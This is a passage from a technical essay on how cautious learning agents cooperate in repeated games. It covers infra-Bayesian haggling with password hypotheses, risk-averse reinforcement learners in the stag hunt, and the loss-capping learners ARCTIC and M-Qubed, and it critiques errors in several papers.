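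The same opening does badly against grim trigger, because the agent's first defection sets off permanent retaliation. The agent gets 3, 1, 0 and 0 before it falls back on ⊤ and gets 1 per round from then on. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* therefore requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning that the agent can get back to the start from any state. Tit-for-tat is resettable because a single cooperative move restores it, but grim trigger is not, because nothing the agent does after a defection will bring cooperation back. According to the post, weaker conditions would do, but an agent that learns by trying things out needs some such condition. A supplier that blacklists any customer who unfairly contests a bill is playing grim trigger, and many real suppliers behave somewhat like this.

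### What the procedure guarantees

The post proves that an agent using this procedure does as well as its best true hypothesis allows, if it is patient enough. Proposition 1 states that if a hypothesis h on the agent's list is true and has positive prior weight, then in the limit as δ approaches 1, the agent's payoff is at least the value of h, whatever the other player does within the limits h sets.

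No observation ever contradicts h, so it stays on the list, and any hypothesis the agent acts on must be worth at least as much. A false hypothesis might give low payoffs before it is ruled out, but only for a limited number of rounds. If the agent passes through the same state of the hypothesis twice, the other player could repeat the rounds in between forever without contradicting the hypothesis. The hypothesis's value would then not be guaranteed if the loop's average payoff were clearly lower. This step uses resettability, because the loop may begin somewhere other than the starting state, and the agent must be able to get back with little loss. Serious losses can therefore come only in rounds that belong to no loop, and a machine with N states allows about N of those.

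The agent loses a limited number of points to each false hypothesis, and its list of hypotheses is finite. The post bounds the total loss at 3|H|N²R points, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the number of states in the largest one, and R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The normalised loss is at most 1 − δ times this bound, so it approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. Proposition 2 extends the result to the infinite class of such machines by letting the list grow as δ rises, though the agent then needs a different policy for each δ.

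When both agents use the procedure, each faces a learner that switches policies whenever it is surprised. The guarantee depends on a true hypothesis, and the only one on the list that describes such a learner may be ⊤, which is true of every player. ⊤ is worth 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the proof guarantees each agent only its security level, which a strict maximin player already has. The argument that the agents will do better than this is informal.

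### Passwords and the problem of timing

Two patient agents may both have a hypothesis that implies they should cooperate, yet fail to cooperate because they test it at different times. One agent cooperates while the other is still testing something else, sees the other defect, and gives up the hypothesis. The agents can't send each other messages to agree on when to test it.

The informal argument gets around this with "password" hypotheses. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a hypothesis holds that the other player will cooperate once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves, such as defect, cooperate, defect, and will keep cooperating as long as the agent does. While the agent is entering the password, the other player may do anything. A wrong move sends the agent back to the start of the password. A patient agent loses almost nothing by waiting, so every password hypothesis of this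 kind has a value close to 2.

As a description of the other player, the hypothesis is more or less superstition. The passwords matter because they make each agent wait for varying lengths of time before it cooperates. Eventually both agents should finish their passwords at the same moment and cooperate. After that, neither sees anything that contradicts its hypothesis, so neither ever has a reason to stop cooperating.

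Here is how that might go for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that have reached the stage of trying passwords. C means cooperate and D means defect. For simplicity, the example assumes that all passwords are equally valuable, which is true in the limit as δ approaches 1.

| Round | Buyer's agent | Seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, completing the password D | C, starting the password CD |
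| 2 | C, expecting C; sees D and drops the hypothesis | D, completing CD |
| 3 | D, starting the password DDD | C, expecting C; sees D and drops the hypothesis |
| 4 | D | D, starting the password DD |
| 5 | D, completing DDD | D, completing DD |
| 6 onwards | C | C |

From round 6 on, each agent wrongly takes the other's cooperation as confirmation that its password worked, and neither will ever observe anything that contradicts this.

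The post turns this into a conjecture for games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome (one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another), such as the stag hunt. If passwords keep at least some fixed share α of each agent's prior weight and vary enough in length, the probability that the agents find the best outcome should go to 1 as their lists grow. The reasoning is that the number of passwords grows much faster than the number of ways the agents' timings can be out of step. If hypotheses have up to N states, an agent tries a new password roughly every N/α rounds, so two agents can be out of step in about (N/α)² ways, while the number of passwords grows like 2 to the power N. With N = 20 and α = 0.1, there are about 40,000 combinations of timings and around a million passwords, so the agents should find a match before they run out of passwords. With N = 10 and the same α,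 there are 10,000 combinations and only about a thousand passwords, so they may well run out first.

The stag hunt is an easy case for this procedure because both agents want the same outcome from the start and only have to coordinate their timing. A maximin player hunts hare, but an infra-Bayesian haggler starts from the most rewarding hypothesis, that the other player will hunt stag, and so hunts stag too.

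However, an agent needs far more patience when its list of passwords is large. An agent that considers all 1,024 passwords of ten moves has at least that many hypotheses, each with eleven states, and the bound on its losses in the prisoner's dilemma is then about 1.1 million points. To bring the guarantee within 0.1 of its target, the agent would have to expect more than 11 million rounds. Grim trigger, by comparison, can support cooperation at a δ of 1/2, which corresponds to two expected rounds. The bound on losses is crude, though, and typical losses may be far smaller.

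Sharp hypotheses also handle accidents poorly. They contain no probabilities, so an agent can't suppose that its partner cooperates 99% of the time and defects by mistake the rest of the time. According to the post, the only hypothesis on the list that fits an opponent who defects at random is ⊤, and the nearest alternative is a machine that cooperates a fixed number of times and then defects once. If the seller's agent ships the wrong grade by mistake after the two agents' behavior has stabilized, the buyer's agent has to drop its password hypothesis and start looking for another.

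### From mutual defection to agreement

The prisoner's dilemma is harder than the stag hunt because each agent's favourite outcome is the other's worst. Both agents begin with the hypothesis that the other always cooperates, which is worth 3 to an agent that defects, so both defect. One round refutes both hypotheses. The agents then try hypotheses that are worth nearly as much. For instance, the hypothesis that the other will always cooperate if the agent itself cooperates in every tenth round is worth 2.9. Both agents still mostly defect, and these hypotheses fail too. As each agent moves down its list, the hypotheses require it to cooperate more often. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls the value of an agent's current hypothesis its demand, and the haggling is the fall in these demands.

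The agents can stop only when their demands are compatible. The most that the seller can get alongside a given demand by the buyer is as follows:

| Buyer gets | Seller gets | How they play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both always cooperate |
| 1.6 | 2.2 | Buyer always cooperates, seller defects in one round out of five |
| 1 | 2.5 | Buyer always cooperates, seller defects in every second round |

No agent can settle for good on more than 2.5, because its partner would then get less than 1, and ⊤ already offers 1.

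If the two agents are similar, their demands fall at about the same speed and reach 2 at about the same time. With enough passwords that lead to mutual cooperation, they could plausibly end up there, according to the post. If the buyer's agent has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses than the seller's, it runs through them sooner and makes the larger concession. They then probably settle on an arrangement like the one in the middle row, where the seller's agent sometimes cheats and the buyer's agent tolerates it.

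Suppose instead that the buyer's agent has so few ambitious hypotheses that its demand quickly falls to 1 while the seller's agent still demands far more. The buyer's agent now picks among all the hypotheses worth 1. It might pick one that has it cooperate in every round while the seller defects in half of them, for payoffs of 1 and 2.5. But ⊤ is also worth 1, and it has a large prior weight because it is so simple. Once the buyer's agent picks ⊤, it defects forever, since nothing can refute ⊤. The seller's agent eventually runs out of hypotheses worth more than 1 and defects too. According to the post, this outcome, with payoffs of 1 each, is the more probable one.

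An agent that gives way too easily thus tends to end up as a strict maximin player, which lowers its partner's payoff as well as its own. This also gives developers an awkward incentive to add ambitious hypotheses. An agent with a few extra ones gets more than 2 against an ordinary partner, but the same stubbornness can leave both agents with 1 if the partner concedes very quickly. How the gains are split depends on the priors each developer chose.

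Compatible demands don't guarantee a settlement either. The agents may already have accidentally refuted many of the passwords they need while testing more ambitious hypotheses. If the settlement is a repeating cycle, such as four rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one defection, they must also enter the cycle at the same point. The post suggests looser passwords that tolerate small departures from the cycle, in the hope that enough of them survive.

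The post conjectures that in two-player games generally, either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, or one player gets only what its most cautious strategy secures and the other plays a best response to that strategy. The second outcome is bad in the prisoner's dilemma but can be quite good in other games. In one of the post's examples, two friends prefer different pubs but would rather be together than apart. If one stubbornly goes to the same pub every time, the other's best response is to go there too.

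If the conjecture is right, it would partly solve the equilibrium-selection problem that Conitzer and Oesterheld raised, because Kosoy expects two players who haggle to typically reach an efficient result. A prior that favours simple hypotheses should also steer agents towards simple agreements. Similarly, if three people are promised a prize for all putting the letters A, B and C in the same order, most choose ABC.

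### Three players can lock each other out

With more than two players, some of them can lock in an agreement without the rest as soon as they can secure their current demands whatever the outsiders do. The outsiders then have to do as well as they can given that agreement. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* gives two examples of how this goes wrong.

In a cake-splitting game, each of three players names another. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two match, everyone gets 1/3. All three start by demanding 5/12, so they keep trying to pair up until two succeed, and that pair stays together for good. Each player has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair, so its expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 it would get if all three agreed not to pair up. The final outcome is still Pareto-optimal, because any change would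 hurt one of the pair.

In the other example the outcome itself is wasteful. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are 3, 3 and 1 or 1, 1 and 3, in that order. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asks for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. All three begin by asking for 3 and get nothing. If their demands then fall at a similar rate, Alice and Bob soon ask for 2 and stop there. The result is 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for all three. To reach that outcome, Charlie would have had to drop to 1 while Alice and Bob were still asking for 3, and nothing in the procedure makes that happen.

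The same reasoning explains the two-player conjecture. Either both players lock in together, which gives an efficient outcome, or one locks in alone on what it can secure without help and the other adapts.

Markets in which agents keep changing partners are harder still. Haggling relies on two agents reaching a good arrangement and staying in it, which they can't do if they meet new partners every round. According to the post, even if each agent could look up its new partner's history, some new idea would probably be needed, perhaps a series of hypotheses in which larger and larger shares of the population cooperate.

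### How much of this is settled

Kosoy has reviewed the post, and says the review is hardly impartial because it covers work done under Kosoy's own guidance. Kosoy thinks the type of outcome the post describes, which Kosoy calls a haggling equilibrium, is new and may be important for understanding how agents interact. But the argument that learning agents will reach it is informal, and in Kosoy's view there isn't even a rigorous conjecture yet. An efficient haggling equilibrium always exists with two players, but Kosoy doesn't know whether one always exists with more. The most similar earlier learners Kosoy mentions are "aspiration-based" ones, which resemble M-Qubed, a learner that caps its losses and still manages to cooperate.

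The single-agent guarantee has a proof, but only for sharp hypotheses. The claims about what two or three hagglers do together are unproven. The post's open problems include adding probabilities and finding one policy that works for every δ. An agent with such a policy would have to keep adding hypotheses, and would occasionally break a good arrangement to test whether it could get more. The hope is that the players would settle down again each time.

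More recent work by Kosoy and Pathak makes progress on the single agent's side. They study robust bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and an adversary picks the outcome within limits that the learner has to discover. The learner's regret is the gap between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself had it known those limits from the start. For the special case in which both the limits and the rewards are linear, they give a polynomial-time algorithm. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A simpler version, which they present first, mixes optimism and pessimism as the haggler does. It makes a deliberately optimistic guess about the limits, then chooses the option with the best worst case under that guess. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so computer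 scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for them. In all these problems the possible outcomes of a round depend only on the current choice, which rules out a partner that remembers being cheated.

Kosoy has sketched five possible worlds that differ in how much one can expect from a finished theory of rational agents, following Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds for complexity theory. In Nihiland, there is no coherent theory of even a single rational agent. In Discordia, such a theory exists but doesn't extend to several agents, and even very sophisticated agents often fail to coordinate because no principle of rationality rules out such failures. In Linguistica, agents come in types, and only agents of the same type can count on doing well together. Reflective oracles would lead to this world, with one type for each choice of solution. In Economica, a single theory covers all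 agents, but some of its requirements make sense only because other agents exist. In Harmonia, agents that meet the standards for acting well alone automatically do well together.

Kosoy thinks Nihiland and Discordia are quite unlikely and the other three are plausible. Haggling would fit Economica if researchers adopted convergence to a haggling equilibrium as a requirement in its own right and looked for efficient algorithms that meet it. It would fit Harmonia if they showed that any agent with good enough single-agent guarantees converges to such an equilibrium anyway. Linguistica is the worrying case for the buyer's and seller's agents, because two agents from different developers would be guaranteed little more than their security levels.

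### A working learner, but no partner to haggle with

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learner based on these ideas (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). They tested it on small problems in which each decision stands alone. Given only ordinary probabilistic uncertainty, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

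In one test of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution, agents choose between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When nearly all worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that wrongly believed such worlds were rare had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to a world being risky. A Bayesian agent with the right prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent still avoided the better option, and its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian agent.

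Aryal and colleagues never test their agent with another learning agent. The closest they come is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses whether the agent will take one box or two. One box always holds 1 point, and the predictor puts 10 points in the other, opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was accurate more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But the predictor follows a fixed rule that the agent knows in advance, so the agent has nothing to learn and nobody to bargain with. The implementation doesn't use the haggling procedure, and it couldn't yet represent even a tit-for-tat partner, whose next move depends on the last round. The researchers leave multi-step decisions to future work.

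## Risk-averse learners in the stag hunt

Reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, can be cautious in a milder and more conventional way than maximin and infra-Bayesian agents. They can subtract a penalty for variable returns from the average return. Such an agent holds an ordinary belief about its partner, but it prefers a guaranteed return of 2 to a gamble between 5 and −5 that averages 2.

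The stag hunt shows how risk aversion affects cooperation. The payoffs below come from *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026).

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

### How the penalty raises the threshold

An agent that believes its partner will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of 10p − 5 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average payoff, therefore hunts stag if p is at least 0.70.

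The payoff from stag takes two values that are 10 apart, so its standard deviation is 10√(p(1 − p)). The payoff from hare never varies. An agent that subtracts β standard deviations hunts stag if

10p − 5 − 10β√(p(1 − p)) ≥ 2.

At p = 0.70 the standard deviation is about 4.6. With β = 0.3 the agent subtracts about 1.4 points, so it values stag at about 0.6. It switches to stag only when p reaches about 0.82. This threshold rises to about 0.94 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2, but it never reaches 1 because an agent that is certain of its partner faces no variance. A maximin player ignores p and compares the worst payoffs, −5 and 2, so it never hunts stag.

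Risk aversion discourages cooperation in the stag hunt because only the payoff from cooperating depends on the partner's action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's defection lowers the agent's payoff by 2 points whichever action the agent chose, so the penalty for risk is the same for both actions and the agent still defects.

Repetition makes the penalty matter again, because the choice between tit-for-tat and always defect is a stag hunt when δ is above 1/2. The buyer's agent cooperates only if it considers the other agent likely enough to play tit-for-tat. With β = 0.3, the required probability rises from 0.67 to 0.79 at δ = 0.6, and from 0.11 to 0.24 at δ = 0.9. A mildly cautious agent therefore still needs very little trust to cooperate in a long relationship.

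### The Price of Paranoia

Ganguly and colleagues argue that this kind of caution backfires when agents learn at the same time. Each agent tries random actions while it learns, so each sometimes sees the other hunt hare by chance. A developer might penalize variable returns to protect the agent from this noise. But the penalty raises the threshold for every positive β, so fewer beliefs support cooperation and the noise can end it more easily.

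They call this the EVaR paradox, after entropic value at risk, the measure of risk they start from. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious decision maker, an agent that uses EVaR judges each action by the least favourable belief in a set. The set contains all beliefs within a certain distance of the agent's own. As β goes from 0 to 1, it grows from the agent's own belief to all possible beliefs, at which point the rule is maximin. Subtracting standard deviations approximates this rule, but the approximation is poor when a payoff has just two possible values. At β = 0.3, the exact rule gives a threshold of about 0.96 instead of 0.82.

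The "price of paranoia" in the title is the ratio of the total payoff players could reach to the total they get if they play maximin. In this game, two stag hunters get 10 between them and two maximin players get 4, so the ratio is 2.5.

The proposed remedy leaves the payoffs alone and damps the learning instead. The learner compares each reward with a baseline, its average reward so far. If the reward is higher, it makes the action it just took more likely, and if the reward is lower, less likely. A single hare from the partner brings a stag hunter −5 and pushes it hard away from stag. The new algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often the partner hunts stag, and multiplies every update that follows a stag hunt by

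1/(1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)).

Updates after a hare hunt are unchanged. The factor is 1 when the partner is fully predictable. With β = 1, it falls to its minimum of 0.8 when the partner hunts stag half the time.

Ganguly and colleagues say that this lowers the threshold in any symmetric coordination game. Their own starting condition supports something weaker. If b is the baseline and Q is the average payoff from stag, stag becomes more likely when

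b + factor × (Q − b) ≥ 2.

If p is 0.70, Q is 2 and the condition holds only if b is at least 2. Damping therefore lowers the threshold for an agent whose baseline is above the payoff from hare, and raises it for one whose baseline is below. If the baseline always equals the average payoff of the agent's current policy, the threshold stays at 0.70. The remedy might help an agent maintain existing cooperation, which is what Ganguly and colleagues mainly want, but it wouldn't help a pair that keeps choosing hare.

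### What the experiment tested

Ganguly and colleagues trained three learners for 3,000 episodes each. Two used RATTL, one with β = 1, which damps the stag updates, and one with β = −1, which amplifies them. The third used PPO, a standard learning algorithm that does neither. The damped learner settled on stag, and still hunted it more than 92% of the time when the researchers added heavy noise to the opponent's behaviour. The amplified learner ended up hunting hare, and chose stag about 10% of the time under the same noise. PPO ended on an unsteady mixture of the two, hunting stag about 63% of the time.

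The opponent in these runs did not learn but drew a new random strategy at every step, whatever the agent did, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that motivates the paper, two agents disrupting each other's learning. It is also unclear whether hunting stag was the right response. If the random draws favour neither action, the opponent hunts stag half the time on average. With the payoffs above, the agent then earns an average of 0 from stag and 2 from hare. The two players' total payoff is still higher when the agent hunts stag, 3.5 against 0.5, because the opponent's own stag hunts succeed more often. An agent judged by total payoff can therefore score well while earning less for its owner than it would by hunting hare.

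The paper also has several plain errors:

- **The sign of β changes.** In the theory, positive β means caution. In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues label the learner with β = 1 "risk-seeking" and the one with β = −1 "risk-averse". In the appendix the labels swap back, and the learners with β = 1 and β = 2 do worst under heavy noise, ending at about 50% stag while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones stay above 90%. The two sets of results fit together only if β is a penalty on payoffs in the appendix and a damping of updates in the main experiment.
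- **The formula for the raised threshold has an extra division.** It divides the increase by 10, the gap between the two stag payoffs. That gap scales the average and the standard deviation alike, so it should cancel. For β = 0.3 the printed formula gives 0.71, which understates the paper's own point.
- **The predicted benefits don't follow from their formula.** For β = 1, the formula for the remedy puts the stag hunt's threshold at 0.68, but the table of predictions gives 0.58. For a second game the formula gives 0.55 and the table 0.45. The third game's figure is correct. By the formula, the remedy widens the range of beliefs that support stag from 0.30 to about 0.32, which is hardly worth having.

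The claim about caution still holds despite these problems. A few lines of algebra are enough to show that penalising variable payoffs makes stag harder to choose. The case for the remedy is much weaker, because the theorem behind it leaves out the baseline and the main test used an opponent that never learns.

### Two learners that settle on hare

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about caution in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, because they trained two learners together. Their agents walk around a small grid, pick up a stag or a hare, and then meet. If both have a stag, each gets 4. An agent with a hare always gets 2, and an agent with a stag gets 0 if the other has a hare. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two when the other agent has a 0.50 probability of bringing a stag. If the agent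 subtracts 0.3 standard deviations of the payoff from its expected payoff, that threshold rises to 0.64.

After 5,000 episodes, the most cautious pairs hunted hare and earned a team return of about 20 per episode. The least cautious pairs hunted stag and reached nearly 60. Risk-neutral learners also moved towards hunting stag.

This result matches the algebra, but it comes from a single random seed. This paper also has a labelling problem, because a larger risk parameter means more caution in its theory but less in its experiments. The experimental labels are probably right, since the learners with large values behave like the risk-neutral ones. The older *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) similarly reports that risk-averse learners cooperate much less in games where players contribute to a common pot.

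The cautious pairs, which hunted hare, had a lower return but lost little when Gonzales and colleagues replaced some of a partner's moves with a fixed one, whereas the stag hunters lost a lot. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their reward when 30% of a partner's moves were replaced. Risk-neutral and barely cautious agents kept less than 40%.

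### Games in which cooperating is the safe action

Caution favors cooperation when defecting is the riskier choice. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. Two agents share a task that one of them can complete alone. If at least one works, both get 1, but each agent that works loses 0.4. Working therefore brings 0.6 whatever the partner does, while not working brings 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. This reverses the stag hunt, because an agent that trusts its partner to work is tempted to do nothing, while a maximin player always works.

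Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, use a related game on a grid. An agent in the cooperation zone gets 2 if the other agent is there too and 0.5 if the other is defecting. An agent in its defection zone gets 3 if the other cooperates and 0 otherwise. Cooperation carries some risk in this game, but much less than defection.

The table shows how a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations changes the choice in each game. The payoff columns list the payoff against a cooperating partner first and a defecting partner second, and p is the probability that the partner cooperates.

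| Game | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays | Risk-neutral agent cooperates if | Cautious agent cooperates if | Maximin player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5 or −5 | 2 or 2 | p is above 0.70 | p is above 0.82 | Defects |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | 2 or 0 | 3 or 1 | Never | Never | Defects |
| Shared task | 0.6 or 0.6 | 1 or 0 | p is below 0.60 | p is below 0.73 | Cooperates |
| Grid game | 2 or 0.5 | 3 or 0 | p is below 0.33 | p is below 0.48 | Cooperates |

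In each case, cautious agents favour the action whose payoff depends less on the partner. Whether that action is cooperative depends on the game, not the agent. Eric Mazumdar of Caltech is an author of all three papers on training cautious agents in these games, and the papers use much the same method. Each agent trains against an imagined adversary that takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's return, but is penalised for straying from the partner's actual behaviour. This training leads agents to hunt hare in the stag hunt, and it stops them from leaving the work to each other in the shared task.

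Qu and colleagues prove that enough caution rules out any given degree of free-riding in two-player shared-task games. They also tested it in a simplified Overcooked, where agents earned a joint reward for delivering onions to a pot and were penalized individually for each step. Ordinary learners always ended up with one agent working and the other idle. When two idle agents from different training runs were paired, they cooked nothing. With enough caution, both agents worked and earned higher rewards, even with partners they had not trained with.

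They tried the same method on pairs of small language models that debate school mathematics problems over three rounds. Cautious training raised the share of problems that both models got right in all six pairings, by between 3% and 19%. The largest gain was from 0.711 to 0.848. In a game of tag, cautious chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones with their training partners, but better with new partners.

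Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, likewise find that when players guard against small changes in one another's behaviour, everyone's equilibrium payoff often rises, including in congestion and in competition between firms.

### Stable learning and cooperative learning

Caution can also make learning more stable. In the grid game, risk-neutral agents have two equilibria, and in each, one agent defects and the other puts up with it. According to Zhang and Mazumdar, this is why the results of risk-neutral training differed from run to run and sometimes never settled. Their ten runs with cautious agents converged faster and much more consistently. By their account, each cautious agent expects that if it defects, the other will too and it will earn nothing, so both cooperate. Together they earn 4 points per step, compared with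 3.5 when one exploits the other.

They also prove a general result. Each agent i has a level of caution τᵢ and a level of randomness εᵢ in its choices. For certain standard forms of the penalties, the game has a single equilibrium if

16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

This condition doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a developer can design learners to meet it without knowing the game. Under further assumptions, their learning algorithm then converges to that equilibrium. Some of their experiments don't meet the condition but still show steadier learning.

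But a method that leaves only one equilibrium may not leave a good one. In a stag hunt, the remaining equilibrium could be either stag or hare. The risk-averse learners on Gonzales and colleagues' grid did converge, but to hare, which has the lower payoff.

### Learners that dislike falling behind

*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020; first presented in 2018) seems to contradict the stag hunt findings, but it concerns loss aversion rather than risk aversion. It uses a game called Battle of the Exes, in which two agents choose between a large reward and a small one, and neither gets anything if both choose the same one. One agent can end up always taking the large reward, or the two can take turns.

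"Loss aversion" in this study means an aversion to earning less than the partner. Each agent adds up both players' rewards over the last two rounds, and if its own total is lower, it subtracts part of the difference from its current reward. An agent that always gets the small reward therefore has its reward reduced every time, while two agents that take turns have equal totals, so nothing is subtracted.

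Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla ran 100 pairs of simple learners for 10,000 episodes, and fair turn-taking appeared much sooner with this penalty than without it. In the version where agents commit to a choice in advance, learners without the penalty reliably took turns only with a discount factor above 0.995 and more than 100,000 episodes, whereas human pairs needed about 25 rounds. Some pairs with the penalty never stopped colliding, though they may only have needed longer to learn.

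This game has no safe option like hunting hare, because either choice gives an agent a payoff of zero if its partner makes the same one. The penalty makes an unequal arrangement less attractive to the agent that gets less from it. In a stag hunt, however, both players get the same payoff when they coordinate, and their problem is trusting each other.

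## Learners that cap their losses and still cooperate

A cautious agent can risk cooperating once it has earned enough to cover the possible loss. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, anything an agent earns beyond its security level of 1 point per round is surplus, and cooperating with a defector uses up 1 point of that surplus. An agent that is already a point ahead can therefore cooperate once and still average at least 1 point per round, even if its partner defects.

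### Cooperating out of surplus

Suppose the buyer's agent keeps a running balance. After each round it adds its payoff and subtracts 1, and it cooperates only if the balance is at least 1. Mutual cooperation raises the balance by 1, defecting on a cooperator raises it by 2, and mutual defection leaves it unchanged. If the supplier's agent cheats, the balance falls by 1. It never falls below zero, so the buyer's agent averages at least 1 per round whatever the supplier's agent does. (With discounting, the agent also divides the balance by δ after each round, because earlier points weigh more.)

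Two agents that start with a balance of zero never earn anything to spend, so they are stuck defecting, like two maximin players.

An initial allowance of one point lets these agents escape mutual defection. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ in the normalised payoff, so the allowance lowers an agent's guarantee from 1 to δ. Two agents with this allowance cooperate in the first round, which takes their balances to about 2, and they go on cooperating for 2 points per round, double what each would earn without the allowance. The guarantee falls less for more patient agents, by 0.01 at δ = 0.99 and by 0.4 at δ = 0.6.

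Tit-for-tat also guarantees δ, but the balance rule is more forgiving. After twenty rounds of mutual cooperation, its balance is large enough for it to keep cooperating through about twenty defections in a row.

An opponent that knows the rule can exploit this, for example by cooperating in odd rounds and defecting in even ones. The agent's balance then alternates between 2 and 1, which is always enough for it to keep cooperating. The agent averages 1 and its opponent 2.5. The rule keeps an agent from falling below its security level, but the agent can still do much worse than its opponent.

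Researchers first developed this kind of accounting in zero-sum games, where the surplus comes from an opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes algorithms by Ganzfried and Sandholm that exploit weak opponents without risking the value of the game in expectation. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines maximin play with a learning algorithm to do much the same with essentially no expected risk.

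### ARCTIC and its risk capital

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, built a learner called ARCTIC that invests its surplus in cooperation. They call the accumulated surplus risk capital and write it as ε, a number between 0 and 1. ARCTIC acts as if its partner were an adversary with probability 1 − ε and a reciprocator with probability ε. The adversary always does whatever hurts ARCTIC most. The reciprocator cooperates more in future if ARCTIC cooperates often enough now, and less if it doesn't. ARCTIC plays its best reply to this mixture, then adds to ε its expected payoff in that round minus its security level.

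An agent can start with much less than a whole point, because it can cooperate with a small probability. For example, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma used here might have an allowance of 0.01 and a partner that cooperates in each round with the probability the agent used in the previous round. The agent first cooperates with probability 0.01, so it loses 0.01 on average if the partner defects. The partner's response is worth 0.02, so the agent can then cooperate with probability 0.02. The amount it can risk doubles every second round, and from round 17 on it always cooperates. Roman and colleagues derive a general formula in which the length of this slow start depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε, so it hardly matters in a long game.

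They trained neural networks to play this way for 100 rounds. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 per round, and mutual defection earns each player 25 points over the game, which is also the security level. Mutual cooperation earns each player 75 in their prisoner's dilemma and 100 in their stag hunt. The table gives each learner's own score. The "trusting learner" always believes that it faces a reciprocator.

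| | Prisoner's dilemma, self-play | Prisoner's dilemma, against an adversary | Stag hunt, self-play | Stag hunt, against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| **ARCTIC, no starting capital** | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| **ARCTIC, starting capital of 1** | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |
| **Trusting learner** | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |

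Starting capital lowered ARCTIC's score against an adversary by about a fifth of a point in the prisoner's dilemma and a quarter of a point in the stag hunt. In self-play, it raised the score by 11 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 46 points in the stag hunt. The ordinary learner scored even higher in stag hunt self-play, but it scored almost nothing against an adversary.

By the accounting argument, two ARCTIC agents with no starting capital should be stuck at 25 in the prisoner's dilemma. They probably reached 34 because some moves were random. If one agent cooperates by accident, it loses a quarter of a point, but the other gains three-quarters of a point that it can invest. The agents fell short of full cooperation because Roman and colleagues trained them to believe that cooperating half the time was enough to keep a reciprocator cooperating. Two players who each cooperate at random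 half the time score 50, so 45 is fairly close to what these beliefs can support.

ARCTIC has the same weakness as the balance rule. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that a selfish partner could get ARCTIC to accept less than its fair share, as long as it still earns more than its security level. Using it also requires knowing that level and which actions count as cooperation, and neither is obvious in a negotiation over delivery terms, for example.

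### M-Qubed

M-Qubed, an older learner, is allowed to lose far more and doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes it as balancing biases towards the best response, caution and optimism.

The best-response bias relies on Q-learning. M-Qubed estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, meaning what both players did in the last round, and discounts future payoffs by a factor of δ = 0.95 per round. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate, or Q-value, a little towards the payoff it just received plus δ times the value of the new situation, so it can learn that defecting now leads to retaliation next round. It normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. If no action looks better than receiving its security level forever, it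 plays its maximin strategy for that round.

M-Qubed limits its losses by tracking how far its total payoff has fallen short of its security level. If the shortfall reaches a fixed tolerance, M-Qubed switches permanently to its maximin strategy. Crandall and Goodrich also have it use the cautious rule more often as the shortfall grows, with a probability equal to the tenth power of the share of the tolerance used up, which is about 0.1% at half the tolerance and 35% at nine-tenths. But in their formulas the cautious rule still picks the action with the highest Q-value until the shortfall reaches the tolerance, so the permanent switch provides nearly all the protection against losses.

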